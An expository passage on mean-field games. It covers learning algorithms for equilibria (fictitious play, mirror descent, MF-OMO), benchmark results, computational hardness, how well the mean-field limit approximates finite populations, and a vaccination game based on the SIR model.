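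Continuous-time fictitious play provably converges under the Lasry-Lions condition. The method also has guarantees in potential games, where all the rewards are slopes of a single function. In the two-route game, for example, when a share p of drivers takes route 1, that route's advantage is 1.4 − 2p, the slope of 1.4p − p². This function peaks at the equilibrium, p = 0.7. Each round of fictitious play moves p towards 0 or 1, whichever direction increases the function, in smaller and smaller steps. Guo and Laurière point out that this is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method.

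### Smoothing the best response

A softmax response gives better actions a higher probability without ruling out the others:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b, Q is the value of an action against the frozen flow, and τ > 0 is the temperature. The response no longer jumps when two actions tie. With two actions and τ = 0.1, the better action gets a probability of 73% if its value is higher by 0.1, and 95% if it is higher by 0.3.

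Guo and Laurière use a game with one state and two actions to show how smoothing and damping work together. If a share p of the population takes action 1, the rewards are a₁ − λp for action 1 and a₀ − λ(1 − p) for action 0, so both actions suffer from crowding. Let B(p) be the softmax probability of action 1. Its slope lies between −λ/(2τ) and 0, and the damped update (1 − α)p + αB(p) converges from any start if

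α < 2 / (1 + λ/(2τ))

With λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, any α below one third is small enough.

Suppose instead that agents prefer the action that others take, with rewards a₁ + λp and a₀ + λ(1 − p). If a₁ = a₀, an even split is still an equilibrium, but the slope of B there is +λ/(2τ), or 5 with the same numbers. The damped update has slope 1 − α + 5α = 1 + 4α, which exceeds 1 for every positive α, so no amount of damping makes the iteration settle at the even split. In each round, a small departure from the even split doubles if α = 0.25 and grows by 4% if α = 0.01. The iteration goes to one of the two other equilibria, where nearly everyone takes the same action.

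### The price of smoothing

Smoothing changes the equilibrium because agents still take inferior actions with positive probability. In the two-route game, the smoothed equilibrium solves τ·ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.4 − 2p instead of 1.4 − 2p = 0.

| Temperature τ | Share on route 1 | Exploitability | Update rates sure to converge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.003 | below 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.666 | 0.023 | below 0.33 |
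| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.081 | below 1 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.116 | all up to 1 |

A higher temperature makes the iteration more stable but moves its limit further from the true share of 0.7, and more iterations don't reduce this bias. Strong smoothing can also remove equilibria. The game where agents prefer company has three equilibria, but its smoothed version has only the even split once τ reaches λ/2.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, observe that the convergence guarantees for learning algorithms in stationary games with a contraction property all require heavy smoothing of this kind. The algorithms are therefore guaranteed to converge to the equilibrium of a different game, and anyone applying them would want to know how different it is from the original.

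For games in continuous time, contraction conditions usually get stricter as the horizon grows. Yan, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games*, prove that smoothing combined with strong enough discounting removes this dependence. If transitions don't depend on the population, their condition is that

[B/(η − B)]·(L/τ)·[1 + B/(δ − B − η)] < 1

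for some number η between B and δ − B. Here δ is the discount rate, B is twice the highest rate at which an agent can leave a state, and L measures how strongly costs depend on the population. The repeated softmax response then converges from any starting policy, over any finite horizon.

The discounting has to be very strong. Suppose there are two phone companies, a customer's cost is the market share of their own company, and customers can switch at a rate of at most 1. With τ = 1, the condition requires a discount rate above about 7.8. A cost one unit of time in the future then counts 0.0004 times as much as a present cost, although customers wait at least one unit on average before a switch takes effect. With τ = 0.1, the discount rate must exceed about 23. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the iteration may well converge for more patient agents.

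### Policy iteration and online mirror descent

Policy iteration is a classical method for a single decision-maker. Each round computes the value of each action, assuming the agent follows the current policy afterwards, and then switches to the best action in every state. With one decision-maker, no round can make the policy worse. This guarantee no longer holds in a game, because everyone switches at once, which changes the flow and therefore the problem the agent is solving. In a game with a single decision, such as the left-right game, policy iteration is the same as plain fixed-point iteration and has the same cycle. The version that uses a softmax instead of the best action is called Boltzmann policy iteration.

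Online mirror descent also evaluates the current policy, but it adds up the values from all rounds before applying the softmax:

Q̄⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Q̄⁽ᵏ⁾ + α·Q⁽ᵏ⁾

π⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = softmax(Q̄⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾/τ)

Only the ratio η = α/τ matters, and it acts as a step size. In the two-route game, each round raises the log-odds of route 1, ln(p/(1 − p)), by η times the route's current advantage. With η = 1, a population that starts with 50% on route 1 moves to 60%, 65%, 67% and 68%, and approaches 70%. The sum keeps growing as long as one route is better, so, unlike a fixed softmax, the process can't stop short of the true equilibrium.

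The step size η must be smaller when the interaction is stronger. Near the equilibrium of the two-route game, the method converges for η below about 4.8. If congestion matters ten times as much (λ = 10), the limit falls to about 0.40. Most convergence proofs under monotonicity cover an idealised continuous-time version with infinitely small steps, so the discrete algorithm used in practice needs separate conditions on η.

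### Weakly monotone games

In rock-paper-scissors, let an agent's reward be the share of the population that it beats minus the share that beats it. The Lasry-Lions sum is then zero for any two populations, so the game is only weakly monotone. A small step towards the actions with higher rewards always moves the population at a right angle to the line joining it to the equilibrium (a third of the population on each action), so every such step takes it further from the equilibrium.

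Aydın and colleagues correct this by pulling each step back towards the starting flow, with a force that fades over time. Their update, for rounds k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, is

ν⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Proj[ (1 − βₖ)·ν⁽ᵏ⁾ + βₖ·ν⁽⁰⁾ + αₖ·r(ν⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

where, for example, βₖ = 2/(k + 2) and αₖ is proportional to 1/√(k + 2). "Proj" means the nearest flow that some policy can produce, which a computer can find in polynomial time. If transitions don't depend on the population and rewards are Lipschitz continuous in it, the method converges to an exact equilibrium without smoothing. When there are several equilibria, it finds the one closest to the starting flow. If two rooms are equally attractive however full they are, a start at 60–40 therefore stays at 60–40.

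The error after n rounds is at most a constant divided by √n, but the constant can be large. With two states, two actions, fifty steps and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound is about 2,000/√n, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 400 million rounds. Aydın and colleagues also show that the method's rate can't be better than 1/√n in general. Their example is the left-right game, which one can solve by hand.

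### Minimising the equilibrium error

MF-OMO, short for mean-field occupation measure optimisation, turns the search for an equilibrium into a minimisation problem. The unknowns are a flow ν, a list of values y for every state and date, and a list of non-negative shortfalls z for every action. The method minimises the sum of three terms:

- the squared error in the forward equation, which is zero if some policy produces ν
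- the squared error in the Bellman equation, which is zero if z is the amount by which each action falls short of the values y
- the sum of z·ν, which is zero if nobody takes an action with a positive shortfall

The total is zero exactly at an equilibrium. If 60% of drivers in the two-route game take route 1, the reward is 0.4 on route 1 and 0.2 on route 2. With y = 0.4, the first two terms are zero, and the third is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, because 40% of drivers take route 2, where the reward is 0.2 lower. In general, if ν is the flow of some policy and y contains the optimal values against it, the total equals the policy's exploitability.

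The method doesn't require monotonicity, a contraction or a unique equilibrium. Guo and Laurière state a guarantee for gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the unknowns in the direction that reduces the total fastest. If rewards and transitions are smooth enough and the search starts close enough to an equilibrium, exploitability tends to zero. From a distant start, the search may get stuck at a point where no small change reduces the total, but the analyst can detect this because the total is still positive.

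When rewards are linear in the population and transitions don't depend on it, one can also find an exact solution by guessing which actions have zero shortfall and which have no users, and solving a linear programme for each guess. This works for the left-right game, but a game with two states, two actions and fifty steps has 2²⁰⁰ possible guesses.

### The concert room

Guo and Laurière compare the iterative methods on a simulated crowd in a concert room. The room, including its walls, is a grid of 15 by 15 cells. Agents start in twenty of the cells and have twenty steps to move towards two attractive points at the lower wall. Moving has a small cost, and there is a congestion cost proportional to the logarithm of the density in an agent's cell. Half of the runs add noise by giving each agent a 50% chance of a further random displacement after each move, which may leave them in place. Every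 method starts from uniformly random moves and gets 1,000 updates.

| Weight of congestion | Noise | Lowest final exploitability reported | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | 0.0077 | online mirror descent, η = 0.1 |
| 1 | yes | 0.00075 | online mirror descent, η = 0.1 |
| 10 | no | 0.53 | softmax fictitious play |
| 10 | yes | 0.17 | fictitious play |

The tenfold increase in congestion reverses the ranking. Online mirror descent with η = 0.1, which was the best method, now has high exploitability. With η = 0.01 it still works, reaching an exploitability of 0.66 without noise and 0.48 with noise. This fits the two-route calculation, in which stronger congestion requires a smaller step. Exploitability is not directly comparable between the two congestion levels, because the rewards are on a larger scale when congestion weighs more.

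At the lower congestion level, plain iteration and its softmax version at a temperature of 0.1 both oscillate at high exploitability. Damping with α = 0.01 is slow at first, as expected when the initial guess still has a weight of 37% after 100 updates. It then begins to oscillate without noise but keeps improving with noise. Noise probably helps by spreading agents over neighbouring cells, so that a change of policy shifts the crowd less abruptly.

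Boltzmann policy iteration also does badly, but this may be largely because it runs at a temperature of 10, a hundred times that of the other softmax methods. The experiment is better evidence of how much the settings matter than of how the methods rank in general.

In a smaller maze with a single starting cell and ten steps, online mirror descent with η = 0.1 again reaches the lowest final exploitability, 0.045 without noise and 0.000095 with noise.

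A traffic example illustrates how computing the mean-field equilibrium of a finite game can save time. For 50 drivers on a small road network, twenty updates of an algorithm for the finite game take about 120 seconds, while twenty updates of online mirror descent for the mean-field version take 0.076 seconds. Guo and Laurière match the number of updates and not the accuracy, so the ratio at equal accuracy could be quite different. However, the finite algorithm's time rises steeply with the number of drivers, while the mean-field algorithm's time stays roughly constant.

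### Distancing and several equilibria

The monotonicity guarantees don't cover the distancing model. Guo and Laurière run it with horizons of 50 and 100 steps and give each algorithm about the same computing time. They compare online mirror descent, fictitious play and a method based on Cui and Koeppl's work with three versions of gradient descent on the MF-OMO problem. The fastest is Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. It quickly brings exploitability below 1% of its initial value at both horizons. No other method reaches that level at the shorter horizon, and only the other two MF-OMO versions do at the longer one.

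MF-OMO can also find different equilibria from different starting points. Guo and Laurière test this on the game in which animals gather for safety, using five sites, three of which share the highest reward. The game has an equilibrium at each of these three sites, with the whole herd gathered there. For each of these equilibria, they draw 20 random starting flows within a given distance of it and run 400 iterations.

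| Distance of the start from the target | Runs that end nearest the target equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 65–75% |
| 0.2 | 50–65% |
| 0.8 | 30–45% |
| 1.0 | 25–45% |

Almost all runs reach some equilibrium, with at most one in twenty missing the accuracy target in any group. But even from the closest starts, between a fifth and a third of runs end at a different equilibrium from the one nearby. From the farthest starts, the share that end at the nearby equilibrium is close to the one in three expected by chance. The theorem guarantees convergence to an isolated equilibrium only from a "sufficiently close" start, and a distance of 0.05 was apparently not close enough here. Many random starts are therefore useful for checking whether a game has several equilibria, though they can't show that all of them have been found.

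### Tests on many games

A single test game can make almost any method look good. *Bench-MFG* therefore sorts stationary games with discounting into classes and provides test games for each.

| Class | Defining property | Test game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No interaction | the population has no effect | moving along a line |
| Contractive | the best-response map brings populations closer | two states with a prohibitive moving cost |
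| Lasry-Lions monotone | crowding lowers rewards | finding a place near a beach bar |
| Potential | one function's slopes give the rewards | spreading out over four rooms |
| Cyclic | each state beats one and loses to another | rock-paper-scissors |
| Dynamics-coupled | the population affects transitions | an epidemic, or a crowd that blocks movement |

It also generates random games and adds a method of its own, particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a collection of candidate policies, usually 200, and moves each one towards the least exploitable policies found so far. The next table gives the average final exploitability over ten random games of each type. The first symbol in brackets shows whether the population's influence adds to the transition probabilities (+) or multiplies them (×), and the second shows the same for rewards.

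| Method | 5 states (+, ×) | 5 states (×, ×) | 25 states (+, +) | 25 states (×, +) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain iteration | 1.65 | 0.073 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Damped iteration | 1.45 | 0.040 | 0.0009 | 0.00003 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 | 0.041 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |
| Boltzmann policy iteration | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
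| Particle swarm | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

Online mirror descent is among the worst methods here, although it was the best in the easier concert room. On the hand-made games it often reaches low exploitability, especially in the cyclic one, but only after careful tuning. Fictitious play does reasonably well throughout, even in games without monotonicity, where no theorem guarantees this. The particle swarm is best in the first column and worst in the last two, because larger games have far more policies to search. With 400 states its exploitability is about 5.3, while plain iteration, damping and fictitious play stay below 0.001.

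Plain iteration does surprisingly well in the games with 25 states, probably because the random influences of many states largely cancel out, leaving a weak interaction. Results for the small games also vary widely. In the first column, the standard deviation for plain iteration is 3.3, twice the mean, so a few unsolved games account for most of the mean. *Bench-MFG* recommends trying plain iteration first, which seems sensible because it takes little computation and its success can be checked immediately by measuring exploitability.

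### Reinforcement learning

The methods so far compute values exactly, which requires known transition probabilities and a table with an entry for every state and action. Reinforcement learning instead estimates values by trial and error, with a simulated agent trying actions while the flow stays fixed. After each action, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table. The outer loop, such as the averaging in fictitious play, stays the same, but sampling and approximation errors add to its own. On the beach-bar game, *Bench-MFG* compares two standard learning algorithms with exact best responses inside fictitious play. All three end at similar exploitability, though they differ along the way. If the simulator may be wrong, agents can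 plan for the worst case within a set of possible transition probabilities. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches* (Wang, 2026) gives an iteration for this problem with a convergence proof.

### Computational hardness

Every guarantee above needs a further assumption, such as monotonicity, a potential, a contraction or a start close to the answer. Some such assumption is probably unavoidable, because Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with finitely many states and actions whose rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous in the population. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for reasons related to Brouwer's theorem, but researchers believe no fast algorithm solves them all. "Complete" means that a fast algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in the class.

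The result holds for stationary games and finite-horizon games. In the finite-horizon case, it holds even if transitions don't depend on the population and rewards are linear in it. Finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game with finitely many players is also PPAD-complete. Replacing many players with a mean field removes the enormous table of joint states, but it doesn't make finding an equilibrium easy in general.

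The theorem implies that no method can solve all of these games in polynomial time, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. It doesn't rule out fast methods for monotone games, such as Aydın and colleagues' method, or methods that work on most games people care about. Checking a proposed policy also remains easy, because computing its exploitability takes only one forward and one backward pass.

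## How well the limit describes a finite population

A policy with zero exploitability in the mean-field game is a best response to the predicted population flow. A population of N players follows that flow only roughly, and each player has a little influence on it. Under mild conditions, the policy is still approximately optimal in the finite game, meaning that if all N players use the mean-field equilibrium policy, none of them can gain much by deviating. Convergence is a separate property, which means that the exact Nash equilibria of the N-player games approach a mean-field equilibrium as N grows. It can fail even in games with two states.

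### Why the equilibrium policy is nearly optimal

Guo and Laurière prove approximation for finite models with a finite horizon, assuming that transitions don't depend on the population and that rewards are continuous in it. Suppose N − 1 players use the equilibrium policy π̂ and one player considers another policy π. Let Jᴺ be that player's expected reward in the N-player game and J(·; ν) the reward against the predicted flow ν. For any small ε and large enough N,

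Jᴺ(π) ≤ J(π; ν) + ε/2 ≤ J(π̂; ν) + ε/2 ≤ Jᴺ(π̂) + ε

The middle inequality holds because π̂ is a best response to ν. The outer two replace the actual population with the predicted flow and then switch back. Since transitions don't depend on the population, the other players' paths are independent, and by the law of large numbers their distribution approaches ν. The deviator shifts the distribution by at most 1/N. Because the reward is continuous in the distribution, a small error in the distribution causes only a small error in the reward. The same bound holds for every π, including the most profitable deviation.

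In the two-route game with N drivers, each driver adds to the traffic on their own route. If the others take route 1 with the equilibrium probability of 0.7, the expected reward is 0.3 − 0.3/N on route 1 and 0.3 − 0.7/N on route 2, so a driver who always takes route 1 gains 0.12/N over one who also follows the equilibrium probabilities. The gain is 0.012 with ten drivers and 0.00012 with a thousand.

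The error usually shrinks more slowly, at a rate of 1/√N, because chance fluctuations in a population of independent players are of that size. They cancel on average in the two-route game only because its rewards are linear. Suppose instead that both routes give a reward of 0.3, but drivers on route 1 lose the amount by which its share exceeds 70%. A 70–30 split is an equilibrium of the limit, where nobody incurs the loss. In a finite population the share exceeds 70% about half the time, and a driver who avoids route 1 gains about 0.014 with 100 drivers and 0.0013 with 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in drivers reduces the error only about tenfold.

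The standard proofs of this rate assume a fixed horizon, independent shocks, and rewards and transitions that are Lipschitz continuous in the population. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, trace the rate to the 2006 paper by Huang, Malhamé and Caines. Without continuity, even the weaker result can fail. If drivers on route 1 lost a fixed amount whenever more than 70% of all drivers took it, they would lose that amount about half the time however many drivers there were, and the gain from avoiding the route would never vanish.

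### Which deviations the theorems cover

Guo and Laurière's theorem covers deviations to policies that depend only on time and the player's own state. In the two-route game with 100 drivers, a driver who could also see where the other 99 had gone would gain about 0.036, compared with 0.0012 for the best deviation without this information. This larger gain still shrinks like 1/√N, because the other drivers don't react.

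In *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016) define a Markov-Nash equilibrium as one in which no player can gain by switching to another policy that depends only on time and their own state. Players could also observe the distribution of states and remember the past, but there is no general theory of equilibrium for games with that information. In the limit, players could not do better by using this extra information, because the population's path is known in advance.

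Their theorem covers more games than Guo and Laurière's. It applies to discounted games with an infinite horizon, in which states can be continuous and transitions may depend on the population. Under mild assumptions, a mean-field equilibrium exists, and its policy is an approximate Markov-Nash equilibrium when the number of players N is large enough.

Most of these results bound a player's expected gain from deviating, averaged over starting positions. If one household in a thousand could gain 10 by deviating and the others nothing, the average gain would be only 0.01, but the policy would be bad for that household. Djete and Touzi give conditions under which the gain is small for every player, whatever their starting position. Under a weaker, more standard condition, their guarantee covers players who start within a distance of the origin that grows as a power of N. The distinction matters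 for variables without a natural upper limit, such as wealth. When the possible states form a compact set, the older results already give a uniform guarantee.

### Errors that grow with the horizon

If transitions depend on the population, an early fluctuation can affect every later period. In the distancing model, if all healthy people go out and the infected share is 0.7% instead of the predicted 1%, then ten periods later it is about 28% instead of 35%. The gap has grown from 0.3 percentage points to nearly 7. It then shrinks, because both paths approach 62.5%.

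In some games, nothing damps small deviations from the limit. Suppose people move between two rooms. At each step, each person lands in room 1 with probability ½ + 2(m − ½), cut off at 0 and 1, where m is the share of people who were in room 1 before the step. Each person incurs a cost equal to the share of people in their room, and can spend the step in the other room for an added cost of 0.1. If the population starts evenly split, it stays evenly split in the limit, so nobody has a reason to switch.

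With a million people, the initial split typically differs from 50–50 by 0.05 percentage points. The gap doubles at every step, so after about ten steps nearly everyone is in the same room. From then on, an agent can save almost 0.9 per step by switching rooms. The agent doesn't need to see the crowd to do this, since they are almost certainly in the full room. Keeping the prediction accurate for one more step requires four times as many people.

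For finite-horizon games with Lipschitz rewards and transitions, Yardim and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much a player can gain by deviating from the mean-field policy. The bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of players, but its constant can grow exponentially with the horizon. They also construct games in which the mean-field policy remains far from equilibrium unless N is exponential in the horizon. A Lipschitz condition alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy is close to equilibrium in a game with many periods and a few thousand players.

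Discounting gives late errors less weight, but sometimes this helps only a little. With a discount factor of 0.9, about 35% of the total weight in the two-room game still falls after the tenth step. Halving that figure would take roughly 9,000 times as many people. A theorem like that of Saldi and colleagues, which holds for a "large enough" population, can therefore require a very large one.

### When exact equilibria converge

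Convergence is harder to prove because the players no longer use a given policy. Their equilibrium policies change with N and may respond to what the others do.

For every N, Gomes and colleagues' two-state game has exactly one symmetric Nash equilibrium. The theorem compares it with the mean-field equilibrium at each date up to the horizon T. Take the mean squared error in the share of players in state 0, and add the mean squared errors in the values of the two states. If TC < 1, the total is at most

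C/(1 − TC) · 1/N

where the constant C depends on the game but not on N. The typical error is therefore of order 1/√N. With C = 2 and T = 0.25, the bound for 10,000 players allows an error of about 2 percentage points in the share. With T = 0.45 it allows 4.5 points, and from T = 0.5 on it gives no guarantee.

The restriction on T arises because errors in the share accumulate forwards in time, errors in the values accumulate backwards, and each kind adds to the other. Gomes and colleagues show that the largest total error E satisfies E ≤ TC·E + C/N, which bounds E only if TC is below 1.

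Later work removed this restriction for games whose master equation has a sufficiently smooth solution. The Lasry-Lions condition guarantees this smoothness in the standard settings. It also makes the mean-field equilibrium unique, so the equilibria of the finite games can converge only to it.

### A finite game that selects one of three equilibria

*On the Convergence Problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) studies a game without that uniqueness. Players move between states 1 and −1, and switching at rate a costs a²/2 per unit of time. The only other cost comes at the end, and it is −M for a player in state 1 and M for a player in state −1, where M is the final share of players in state 1 minus the share in state −1. Everyone therefore wants to finish in the majority.

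If the horizon is long enough, the mean-field game has exactly three equilibria. For T = 2, the possible values of M are the solutions of

4M³ − 3M = m₀

where m₀ is the initial difference between the shares. If 60% of players start in state 1, then m₀ = 0.2 and the equation has the following solutions.

| M | Final share in state 1 | Average cost per player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 95% | −0.64 |
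| −0.07 | 47% | 0.00 |
| −0.83 | 8% | −0.46 |

In the last equilibrium, the initial majority abandons its state because everyone expects it to. This self-fulfilling expectation is possible in the limit but not in the finite game, where players respond to the current head-count instead of a forecast. Just before the end, the majority can hardly change, so its members stay where they are. Majority players a moment earlier can foresee this, so they stay too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. Cecchin and colleagues prove that for every N, players in the majority never switch, so an initial lead can only grow. As N increases, the Nash equilibrium converges to the mean-field equilibrium in the first row.

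All three equilibria nevertheless give approximate equilibria of a large finite game. If every player uses the policy from one of them, no player can gain much by switching to another policy that depends only on time and their own state. But an analyst who computes the 8% equilibrium learns nothing about the exact equilibrium of the finite game.

The values converge at rate 1/N and the players' paths at rate 1/√N, but the constants grow without limit as the initial split approaches 50–50. Near an even split, either side can have the majority at the start by chance. If each of 100 players starts in state 1 with probability 0.52, state 1 has fewer than half of them about 31% of the time, and the population then usually ends up on the other side. With 10,000 players this almost never happens. At exactly 50–50, Cecchin and colleagues' simulations suggest that the population ends up on either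 side with equal probability even in the limit, which a single deterministic flow can't describe.

### Selection in potential games

The two-state game is a potential game, so a single function summarises the players' incentives. This function is the average switching cost minus M²/2, and its values in the three equilibria are about −0.24, 0.01 and −0.11. The finite game selects the equilibrium with the lowest value. It is natural to conjecture that this holds for potential games in general, but until recently the only supporting examples were this game and one other one-dimensional game.

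Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for Linear Quadratic Potential Mean Field Games*, prove convergence to the mean-field limit for a class of games. Each player controls a position whose dynamics are linear apart from random noise. The cost is quadratic in both the control and the distance from a target that depends on the population's average position. Averaging the N players' optimality conditions gives the optimality condition of a single hypothetical decision-maker who controls the average position. As N grows, the noise in the average and some extra cost terms disappear, leaving a control problem without randomness.

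The average path of every mean-field equilibrium is a stationary point of this problem, meaning that small changes to the path have no first-order effect on the cost. Only the lowest-cost paths can be limits of the finite-population Nash equilibria. For almost every initial average, there is one such path, and the finite-population equilibria converge to it. In symmetric examples with several lowest-cost paths, the limit is random, and each of these paths is equally likely.

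The theorem concerns open-loop equilibria, in which players' plans can depend on the random shocks but don't change when somebody deviates. It also requires that players affect one another only through the average position, so many potential games fall outside it.

In the two-state game, the players' average cost is the switching cost minus M². This differs from the potential, but the same equilibrium minimises both. Cecchin and colleagues point to a related model, by Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom, in which the equilibria that survive aren't the ones with the lowest cost for the representative player. A large population therefore won't necessarily reach the equilibrium that is best for its players.

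### Threats that disappear in the limit

Convergence can fail even when the mean-field equilibrium is unique. In the prisoner's dilemma of Doncel and colleagues, the only mean-field equilibrium is universal defection, with a cost of 4 per player. With finitely many players, the threat of defection can sustain cooperation, with a cost of 2 per player. Cooperation remains an equilibrium however large N becomes, so the difference in cost persists.

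Doncel and colleagues prove convergence for a class of strategies that excludes abrupt reactions to a change of 1/N in the distribution. Their counterexample also shows that the folk theorem, under which patient players can sustain many outcomes by threatening to punish deviators, doesn't carry over to mean-field games. The finite game also has equilibria that converge, including the one in which everybody always defects.

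The importance of this failure depends on what players can observe. To sustain cooperation through punishment, they must notice a single defection and never mistake an accident for a deliberate one. If each of a thousand players defects by mistake in 0.1% of periods, the chance of a period without any defection is only 37%, and cooperation soon collapses. Punishment is therefore a realistic concern for a few dozen firms that watch one another's prices, but unlikely to matter for a city's commuters.

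Random noise in the players' own movements has a similar effect. Cecchin and colleagues report that, for a broad class of games with continuous random motion, limits of Nash equilibria are always mean-field equilibria, even if players observe one another's states. For this to hold, the definition of equilibrium must allow the population flow to be random.

### Large players and small neighbourhoods

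All these results assume that each player has only a negligible influence. Suppose a delivery company owns 20% of the vehicles in the two-route game and individual drivers own the rest. If the company follows the equilibrium policy by sending its whole fleet along route 1 with probability 0.7, the share on that route is either 76% or 56%, and never close to 70%, however many individual drivers there are.

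The company also has no reason to behave like this. If 70% of the other drivers take route 1, the company earns an average of 0.216 per vehicle with its policy. It would earn 0.304 by sending 60% of the fleet along route 1 and 40% along route 2. To find this split, it has to account for how its own vehicles change the traffic, which a representative agent ignores.

The small drivers' policy must also depend on the large player's move. If they see where the fleet has gone, they can restore the 70–30 split, but 62.5% of them must take route 1 when the fleet takes route 1, and 87.5% when it takes route 2. The large player's state acts as a common shock, as in the stopping game of Yu and colleagues, but unlike a market crash or the weather, it depends partly on the large player's choices. The mean-field approach still works for the small players, but the model has to include the large one separately.

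Anonymity can fail even when no player is large. Suppose 25% of a city is infected and each person meets the same ten others every day. The infected share among those ten typically differs from 25% by about 14 percentage points, however large the city is. The size of this error depends on how many others each player interacts with, which may be far below N. Each person's risk also depends on which people are infected. Guo and Laurière mention extensions with several classes of agents and with networks, where each agent responds to a weighted average over different types. These extensions drop the assumption that everyone faces the same distribution, but each average must still include enough agents for chance variation to cancel out.

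### Fifty drivers on a road network

The limit is useful in practice because it saves so much computation. Guo and Laurière compared two methods in a traffic game with 50 drivers, on a road network associated with Braess's paradox, in which an extra road can make every journey slower. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which learns from sampled rounds of play how much better other choices would have been, took about 120 seconds. The mean-field method took 0.076 seconds for the same number of updates. The two methods did not reach the same accuracy.

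The timing also doesn't show how good the mean-field policy is for 50 actual drivers. Guo and Laurière's approximation theorem doesn't apply because congestion changes the drivers' transitions, and because the model rounds travel times to whole steps, which makes travel times jump as traffic increases. The network's capacity stays fixed as the number of drivers rises, so each number of drivers has its own mean-field game. A direct test would simulate 49 drivers who use the policy and estimate how much the fiftieth could gain by departing from it.

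## Vaccination and the gap between equilibrium and social optimum

In the forestry model, owners who act separately earn less than owners who cooperate. Vaccination during an epidemic raises the same problem. A vaccinated person can no longer infect others, but people who decide only for themselves have no reason to consider the infections they would prevent in others.

### When to stop vaccinating

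The standard epidemic model, called SIR, divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2020), in *A Mean Field Game Analysis of SIR Dynamics with Vaccination*, turn it into a game in which each susceptible person chooses a vaccination rate v between 0 and a maximum V. Vaccination gives lasting immunity. If S and I are the susceptible and infected shares and everyone uses the rate v, then

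dS/dt = −βSI − vS

dI/dt = βSI − γI

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and γ is the recovery rate.

A vaccination costs c_V, and being ill costs c_I per unit of time. Let u_S and u_I be the lowest expected costs from now on for a susceptible and an infected person. Recovered and vaccinated people have no further costs. For a given path of I, the Bellman equation for a susceptible person is

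−du_S/dt = min { βI·(u_I − u_S) + v·(c_V − u_S) }

with the minimum over all v from 0 to V. The expression is linear in v, so the best response is bang-bang. Its switching function is

D = u_S − c_V

This is the expected cost of staying susceptible minus the cost of vaccination, so the person vaccinates while D is positive.

D can change sign only once. Liu and Dayanıklı prove this for a model that also includes social distancing, and the argument is short. Until the final date T, u_I is larger than u_S, because a susceptible person who never vaccinates falls ill later than someone who is already infected, or not at all, and so expects to spend less time ill before T. At any moment when D is zero, the term with v vanishes and the Bellman equation becomes

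du_S/dt = −βI·(u_I − u_S) < 0

So D is decreasing whenever it reaches zero, and it can change sign only from positive to negative. At T no risk of infection remains, so u_S is zero and D is negative. The best response is therefore to vaccinate at the maximal rate until a certain time and then stop, or never to vaccinate.

This holds for any path of infections, so a single number, the stopping time, determines a best response. If the others vaccinate for longer, the risk to those who remain falls, and each of them wants to stop sooner. The best-response map is therefore decreasing, as in the forestry model, and Doncel and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique.

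### What the planner counts

A planner who controls everyone's vaccination minimises the total cost

∫ (c_I·I + c_V·v·S) dt

Let W(S, I) be the lowest total cost from state (S, I) onwards. The planner vaccinates while ∂W/∂S, the cost of having one more susceptible person, exceeds c_V. An individual compares c_V with u_S, which covers only their own illness, whereas ∂W/∂S also covers the illness of anyone they might infect.

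If the epidemic runs its full course, both stopping rules become explicit. Let r_V be the cost of a vaccination, r_I the total cost of an infection, and p the chance that a susceptible person still catches the disease if vaccination stops now. This chance satisfies

1 − p = exp(−(β/γ)·(I + pS))

In Laguzet and Turinici (2015), in *Individual vaccination as Nash equilibrium in a SIR model*, individuals stop when p = r_V/r_I. The planner stops when the number of infections prevented by one more vaccination equals the same ratio. Differentiating the equation for p gives this number as

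p / (1 − (β/γ)·(1 − p)·S)

Here (1 − p)·S is the share of people still susceptible when the epidemic ends. Multiplied by β/γ, it gives the number of people one case would infect at that stage, which is below 1. The denominator is therefore less than 1, so a vaccination prevents infections in other people as well as protecting the recipient.

Doncel and colleagues prove that the planner's policy is also to vaccinate at the maximal rate and then stop, and that people in equilibrium always stop earlier. They conclude that vaccination should always be subsidised.

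### A worked epidemic

Laguzet and Turinici give an example with β = 73 and γ = 36.5 per year, so an infection lasts ten days on average and one case infects two people in a fully susceptible population. At the start, 75% of people are susceptible and 10% are infected. Vaccination costs half as much as infection (r_V = 0.5 and r_I = 1). If the maximum vaccination rate is 10 per year, which reaches about 2.7% of the remaining susceptible people each day, solving the equations numerically gives the following results.

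| | No vaccination | Equilibrium | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccination stops after | – | 10 days | 19 days |
| Share vaccinated | 0 | 16% | 25% |
| Share ever infected | 64% | 46% | 39% |
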